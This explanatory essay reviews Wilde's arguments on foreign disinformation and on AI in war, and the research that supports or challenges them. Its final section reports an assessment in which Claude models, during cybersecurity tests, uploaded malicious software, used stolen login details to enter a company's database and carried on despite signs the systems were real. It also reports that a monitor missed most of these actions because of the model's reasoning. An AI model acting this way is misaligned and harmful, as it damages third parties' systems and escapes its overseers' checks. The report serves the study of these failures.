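In his own article in March, Wilde called the effect of foreign propaganda an open question. In the May essay, he and his co-authors stated without qualification that foreign disinformation does not influence a significant proportion of Americans. Research had not settled the question between the two, and the March wording fits the evidence better.

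### The story of the yachts

Their main example looked like a clear case of Republicans repeating Russian propaganda. It was a false story that advisers to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought two yachts for $75 million. In late 2023 Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, posted a link on X to an article about it from the Strategic Culture Foundation, which the US Treasury had already sanctioned as a front for Russian intelligence. Two weeks later J. D. Vance, then a senator, complained on a podcast about people who would cut Social Security so that one of Zelensky's ministers could buy a bigger yacht.

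In July 2023, Vance told a Florida audience that he did not want to impoverish grandparents to "send another yacht to Volodymyr Zelensky". The Russians took up the yacht rumour about five months later and presented it as reported fact. Rid told Hendrix that a two-minute search on X had turned up several posts older than the Russian article. He was annoyed with a journalist who had called the story a Russian success without checking for earlier posts.

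The authors compare this with a Soviet and East German campaign in the 1980s that spread the claim that the US Army had created HIV in a laboratory. Historians have shown that far-left activists in America started the rumour and the communist agencies only amplified it.

The yacht example gives the authors a good case that Russia did not invent the rumour, but a much weaker one that its help made no difference. Greene linked to the Russian article, so the Kremlin's version reached a member of Congress who was campaigning against aid to Ukraine. Rid's search also relied on a cut-off date, which cannot show who was behind the earlier posts.

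### Wilde and his co-authors

The authors had different worries in the interview with Hendrix, and Wilde talked mostly about the attitudes of American officials. He thought they were starting to assume, as Russia's rulers do, that somebody must be orchestrating any shift in public opinion. He complained that people in the TikTok debate treated Americans as "sheep or empty vessels". He supported aid to Ukraine, but said that blaming Russia for the quarrel over it excused American leaders from making the case for it themselves.

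Belogolova said that when she worked at Facebook, policymakers often sent her supposed Russian campaigns that turned out to be Americans talking to one another. Before the 2018 midterm elections, she recalled, the Internet Research Agency put up an easily traced website that told Americans they were powerless to stop it. The agency was apparently trying to exploit its own reputation. Eady and colleagues had similarly suggested that the 2016 campaign may have had its largest effects by convincing Americans that it had worked.

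Rid pointed to financial incentives, saying that contractors in Moscow exaggerate their results to their sponsors and that firms around Washington do the same. He also called the focus on social media a distraction, because the more important operation in 2016 was the theft and leaking of emails. Belogolova added that the leaks got little attention on social media until journalists reported on them. This qualifies Wilde's argument, since a leak that newspapers report reaches far more people than a troll's post does. The leaks could therefore have had a large effect even if the trolls had little.

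Hendrix also asked how their view differed from that of the Republican congressman Jim Jordan, Elon Musk and others who see talk of disinformation as a cover for liberal control of speech. Belogolova defended research on influence campaigns and called attacks on the researchers dangerous. Rid said that calling disinformation a hoax is another way of ignoring it, and so helps America's adversaries. Wilde also condemned the harassment of researchers, but said that anyone who referees a political argument becomes a participant in it and should expect some of the hostility that follows.

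### The critics

Some scholars think sceptics misdescribe misinformation research. Kharazian and colleagues at the University of Washington made this argument in a January 2024 reply, *Some Criticism of Misinformation Research Fails to Accurately Represent the Field it Critiques*. The National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) cites the reply for the point that this research did not begin with Brexit or the 2016 election, and lists decades of earlier work on rumours, propaganda and conspiracy theories. The criticism about origins hardly applies to Wilde, who starts his own account in the 1920s and cites Kharazian and colleagues as evidence that scholars disagree.

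Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *Why misinformation must not be ignored*, are harder for him to answer. They reject two common claims, that misinformation is too rare to matter and that it has no causal influence on notable events, and they worry that policymakers will conclude they can safely ignore it. Wilde writes about foreign propaganda, a much smaller subject, but he relies on similar claims and recommends ignoring some of it. Readers can also overstate his position. The retired diplomat Wanlund, in *Worried About Disinformation?*, summed up the March article as showing that "there's no evidence that it's working". Wilde had cited some evidence that it works, though he thought newer studies contradicted it.

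Estimates of how common misinformation is depend on what researchers count. Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw (2024), in *Misinformed about misinformation*, note that one study counted only false claims from unreliable clickbait sites and found that the average user saw very little. Researchers who include fiercely partisan material from mainstream outlets find much larger effects. The psychologist Sander van der Linden, one of Ecker's co-authors, says in Undark's *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024) that researchers still need a way to add up everything a person sees across platforms.

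Pasquetto and colleagues prefer to ask when and how misinformation matters, rather than whether it does. They point to diaspora communities in Western countries, which influence operations target directly. A national sample of 1,496 people would contain very few members of any one of these communities, so Eady's result is little evidence that they are unaffected.

Berger (2024), who writes about extremism, objects to counting views at all, because a post that few people see can still reach a large audience if one of them repeats it on television. The yacht story spread in roughly this way, from an obscure website to a congresswoman's account, and averages across ordinary users would not show that.

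Other scholars also share Wilde's doubts. *We Failed The Misinformation Fight. Now What?* (2025), from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), finds that scholars who helped establish the worry about misinformation are now among the sharpest critics of that worry. *Global Crisis or Overblown Problem?* concludes that the two sides of the debate disagree less than they seem to. That is plausible in Wilde's case, since he and his critics all think that local conditions matter and that broad claims about influence usually go beyond the evidence.

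### Propaganda made with AI

Wilde mentioned artificial intelligence only briefly in *From Panic to Policy*. He wrote that as AI threatened to produce a flood of synthetic content, "hypervigilance is likely to be ineffective" and would use up attention that people needed for other things. He was discussing how to respond to fakes, but he also made the broader claim that nobody can mould people's views with much skill or much expectation of success. Newer research seriously challenges that broader claim.

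Researchers now test AI persuasion directly by having people discuss a political issue with a chatbot trying to change their minds, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) notes that earlier experiments had moved attitudes by ten percentage points or more, and its own experiments also found sizeable effects on political behaviour. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI now does better than expert human persuaders. Conversation seems to succeed where the posts and advertisements Wilde had in mind mostly failed. By comparison, Eady and colleagues cite experiments in which campaign advertising moved vote choice by about 0.7 points.

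An experiment is still very different from an election, as *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) shows. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them about a $15 minimum wage or college tuition rates for illegal immigrants. In the immigration test, some watched an unrelated video, some watched a human advocate for up to a minute, and some talked with one of four chatbots. This compares persuaders fairly because everyone in a group gets the same kind of treatment. But a foreign state has to find an audience and hold its attention while rival campaigns argue back. Voters have also usually thought longer about a presidential candidate than about tuition rates, and a change of mind in a survey may fade before polling day.

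Wilde's argument therefore now depends more on propaganda's limited reach than on people's resistance to persuasion. To judge an AI-made Russian campaign, researchers would need to measure who received the material, how often, and what else they received, as Eady's team did for 2016. Cheap AI text does not by itself solve the troll farm's old problem of reaching people who do not already agree.

Chatbots may avoid that problem because people choose to use them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites a study of how people used chatbots in political discussions on X during Portugal's 2025 elections. Someone who asks a chatbot about an election has already given it their attention, which a troll has to compete for. If a foreign government could influence the chatbot's answers, the small audiences of 2016 would be a poor guide to the power of its propaganda.

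## What has he written about artificial intelligence in war?

Wilde thinks artificial intelligence can make armed forces faster without making them better at winning wars or understanding their enemies. He argued this in three articles between October 2023 and June 2025, the last with Rupert Barrett-Taylor, a former British government analyst who had worked in Afghanistan. The articles are mostly about the people and institutions that use AI, and much less about how AI systems behave.

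### Reading intentions in a crisis

*The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions*, published in Just Security in October 2023, is about signalling, the actions and statements by which one state shows another its intentions and resolve. Wilde's example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. He cites military scholars who think President Kennedy's main question was how far the Soviet Union was willing to go. Kennedy could not learn that from the number of missiles or their flight times.

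Wilde fears that automated decisions will make it harder to tell what an adversary intends. If software opens fire on an aircraft, the other side has to work out whether a leader ordered it, a designer specified the software's goal badly, or the data was wrong. People also tend to see intention where none exists, so they may mistake a malfunction for an attack. Human decisions can mislead in the same way. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's approval, and Kennedy had to guess what it meant.

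Wilde also cites research suggesting that national security experts forgive a machine's error less readily than a human's. His description matches *Algorithms and Influence* by Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), which reports two survey experiments that asked American experts about crises between states where either people or AI did some of the military work. The experts thought an accident that killed American troops deserved more retaliation if a rival's AI-enabled weapon was involved than if only human operators were.

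Wilde does not mention that the same study also found experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. AI made them more willing to retaliate in one situation and more cautious in another, so the study doesn't show that AI makes war more likely overall.

Other experiments give mixed support to his fears. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games held in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. Researchers randomly varied what the players knew about a rival's use of AI. The rival's level of AI seemed unlikely to change how much risk of escalation the players saw. Virginia Commonwealth University describes two large simulations by a researcher named Whyte, in which military and policy professionals hesitated and asked for more intelligence when AI had authority to make decisions,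 but behaved much as usual when it was only a tactical aid. These results give more support to Wilde's view that automation creates uncertainty than to his view that it leads to escalation.

Having a machine do the interpreting might not help either. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes 21 simulated nuclear crises in which language models played the leaders. The simulations included accidental escalations, which occurred in 18 of the games, and the models tended to read an opponent's accident as a sign of the opponent's character. One of the models was GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced, so current models may do better.

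Automation could also be dangerous by making some signals clearer. Schwartz and Horowitz gave an example in War on the Rocks in August 2026, in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervenes. NATO might doubt the threat, because carrying it out could lead to Russia's own destruction, but might take it more seriously if a computer would carry it out automatically. NATO would then understand Russia's intentions and still be in great danger. Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that AI's effect on stability between nuclear powers depends mainly on whether each remains confident that it could strike back after an attack. Wilde's article hardly discusses this.

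Wilde's remedy is more diplomacy. He thinks that as people become less involved on the battlefield, governments will probably need more human contact with each other, including the kind of negotiations and confidence-building measures that the Cold War rivals used. He also thinks officials should decide how to divide tasks between people and machines, and tell allies and adversaries their decision. Wilde admits that other states may not act in good faith. Compliance would also be harder to check than it is with missiles, which inspectors can count, because a government can change its software overnight.

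### Drones and the stalemate in Ukraine

Wilde applied similar doubts to the war in Ukraine in *Technology alone won't break the stalemate in Ukraine*, which Foreign Policy published in March 2024. Congress was holding up American aid, and Ukraine's counteroffensive had stalled. Trained soldiers and artillery were scarce, so Ukraine's supporters were turning to drones and AI. Wilde found this understandable but warned that overestimating these technologies could make the stalemate more permanent. He wrote that a strategy centred on technology had already helped turn the Kremlin's expected three-day war into a two-year war of attrition.

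That last point is partly to the technology's credit. For Ukraine, a stalemate was much better than the quick defeat Moscow had planned, and anything that helps a smaller army hold its ground is valuable even if it can't win the war. Wilde's argument works best as a warning against treating drones as a substitute for soldiers and shells.

AI has since become much more common at the front. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that dozens of Ukrainian units use an autonomous drone from Yaroslav Azhnyuk's companies, and that Azhnyuk says AI can make a force "10,000 times more effective". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, calls the war one of the largest revolutions in military affairs in history, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). Both men run companies that make military drones.

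Noah Sylvia's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare*, published by RUSI in November 2026, is closer to Wilde's view. Sylvia finds that AI and automation have mattered less to Ukraine's successes than joining separate systems and data. This supports Wilde's doubts about AI, though Sylvia still gives digital technology a good deal of credit.

### Efficiency and the aims of a war

In June 2025, Wilde criticised how Western armed forces fight. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025), in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, argue that these forces increasingly fight a digital picture of the enemy, built from whatever their sensors can measure. Software then turns this picture, which records the enemy's actions but not their reasons for fighting, into lists of targets.

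The article distinguishes precision from accuracy. A Swiss watch may keep time to a fraction of a second, but it is no use if its owner set it three hours slow. Similarly, a missile can land exactly where its operators aimed it and destroy the wrong building.

Barrett-Taylor and Wilde also distinguish efficiency, which means saving time and labour, from efficacy, which means achieving the aim of the war. They take the distinction from the military historian Martin van Creveld. An army that doubles the number of targets it hits each day has become more efficient, but it may be no closer to winning. Van Creveld thought the two could work against each other. For example, the Pentagon introduced computers to cope with the information that modern war requires, but the computers then produced far more of it.

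To show how attractive precision became, the authors give the share of munitions that were precision weapons in three wars:

- 8 per cent of American fire in the 1991 Gulf War
- 29 per cent of NATO fire in Kosovo in 1999
- 68 per cent in the 2003 Iraq War

These figures show a large shift towards guided weapons over twelve years. They don't show how many weapons the forces fired in total, whether they chose the right targets, how many civilians they killed or whether the strikes helped them win. The first figure covers only American forces and the second covers all of NATO, so the two are not strictly comparable.

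The authors cite individual campaigns as evidence that precision often disappoints. American strikes aimed at senior Iraqi leaders in 2003 missed them and killed more than 100 civilians. In Afghanistan, years of industrial-scale targeting did not stop the insurgents from retaking the country. In the Vietnam War, the US Air Force used computers and jungle sensors against North Vietnamese supply routes in Laos. The effort had mild success at best, and the enemy easily fooled the sensors.

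These cases show that good targeting does not guarantee victory, but hardly any weapon does. Armies also need to know whether they would have done worse without it, which the article does not address. The authors accept that precision strikes seemed decisive in the Gulf War, where the aim was to drive an army out of Kuwait. Targeting may suit some wars better than others.

Their most unusual claim is that targeting is also a means of control inside armed forces. The people who run the sensors and software gain influence over how everyone else fights, and knowledge that doesn't fit their systems gets less attention. The authors' example is the Human Terrain Teams, which the United States sent to Iraq and Afghanistan to study local culture. Commanders arguably set the teams' work aside as remote surveillance and targeting took over. This could reflect a struggle for influence, but commanders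 may also have found the work unhelpful, and one example isn't enough to tell which.

### The danger of dependence

Wilde states his worry about AI most clearly in the 2025 article. He and Barrett-Taylor worry less about automation and AI becoming lethal by turning sentient or deliberately malicious than about their users becoming "irreversibly beholden" to them through a "less-than-deliberative path dependency". Path dependency means that early choices make later ones harder to change, so an army might become unable to manage without AI even though nobody had decided that it should. Wilde and Barrett-Taylor do not say that hostile AI is impossible.

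Their example from civilian life doesn't quite show this. Shops installed self-checkout machines to save on staff, then lost the savings to maintenance, theft and unhappy customers. But a shop can see such losses in its accounts and hire cashiers again, whereas an army may not discover what it has lost until it is at war.

The American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026 provides a better test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the US military's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps to identify targets. Before the war, an army unit using Maven needed only twenty people to match a targeting cell of more than two thousand from the 2003 Iraq War. Against Iran, Maven reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time.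 These large gains in efficiency also suggest how dependence could become hard to reverse, because an army that stops training the other two thousand people cannot quickly go back to the old method.

In *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (Lieber Institute, 2026), law professors Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett reach a conclusion close to Wilde's. They cite reports of about 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran and US Central Command's claim that it was generating 1,000 targets an hour. They argue that if AI leads to more strikes, civilians may suffer more even when each strike is precise. They also think outdated data may have contributed to the strike on a girls' school in Minab, in which case the strike would have been precise but not accurate.

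It is still unclear how much of this harm AI caused. American officials have confirmed that AI assisted the airstrikes, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*, but the death toll does not separate the strikes that AI helped to plan from the rest. People working without AI can also bomb a school because of an outdated map. Much depends on the rules commanders set. According to early reports, Israeli operators in Gaza had only seconds to check suggestions from Lavender, an AI system. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected how much uncertainty commanders would accept.

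Training may reduce dependence on AI. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point to identify a military target, gave them advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. The cadets were less likely than 702 members of the public of similar age and education to trust the algorithm too much. However, a twelve-minute survey is much less demanding than a night of air raids. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people over-relied more on automation that was consistently very accurate, so better AI could make the problem worse.

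### The case for military AI

Wilde's articles say little about the possibility that AI could make war less deadly. Wood (2025) argues in the Texas National Security Review that autonomous weapons, despite "very real limitations", are a further step towards less brutal and bloody warfare. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, insists that people must answer for decisions to kill, but adds that refusing to use AI where it could reasonably reduce civilian harm may also be a moral failing.

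The destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 supports their argument. The combat system on the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew rejected that reading under extreme stress and shot the plane down, killing all 290 people on board. Anyone arguing against military AI has to count deaths like these as well as those that machines help to cause.

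### AI models that broke into real systems

Wilde's articles on AI deal mainly with armed forces and diplomacy. They barely touch on alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably act as people intend, so they are not a full account of AI risk. This focus is reasonable, and *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) likewise concentrates on how existing systems affect decisions to go to war. But many people in Wilde's field have wider worries. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most of the national security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership.

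In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests that an outside company had built. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded malicious software to a public repository that programmers use. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

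Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models' written reasoning repeatedly referred to the internet as a simulation. It withdrew that explanation after further experiments. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and misaligned, and that their reasoning was biased towards finishing the task. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions and no goals beyond their assigned tasks.

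Some of this fits Wilde's 2023 article well. He had quoted Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary, as saying that "error is as important as malevolence", and here a human error made this possible. Wilde had also warned about AI developed in simulated environments. Anthropic thinks training in simulations may have made its models too quick to conclude that they were in a simulation.

Dependence, however, does not describe what Mythos 5 did. The testers were trying it out before its release and did not rely on it. The harm came from the actions the model chose, and a user who could easily have managed without AI would have faced the same risk. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde contrast malicious machines with dependent users, but this leaves out a machine that has no malice and does serious damage to complete a task.

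Anthropic believes such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack, but military hackers would tell it to do so. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates predict real-world behaviour.

Relying on AI could make this kind of failure harder to catch. Anthropic found that one of its AI monitors would have flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the setting as simulated. The figure rose to about 50 per cent when the reasoning was removed. Commanders who relied on a monitor like this might not learn of an attack on the wrong target until the victim told them.
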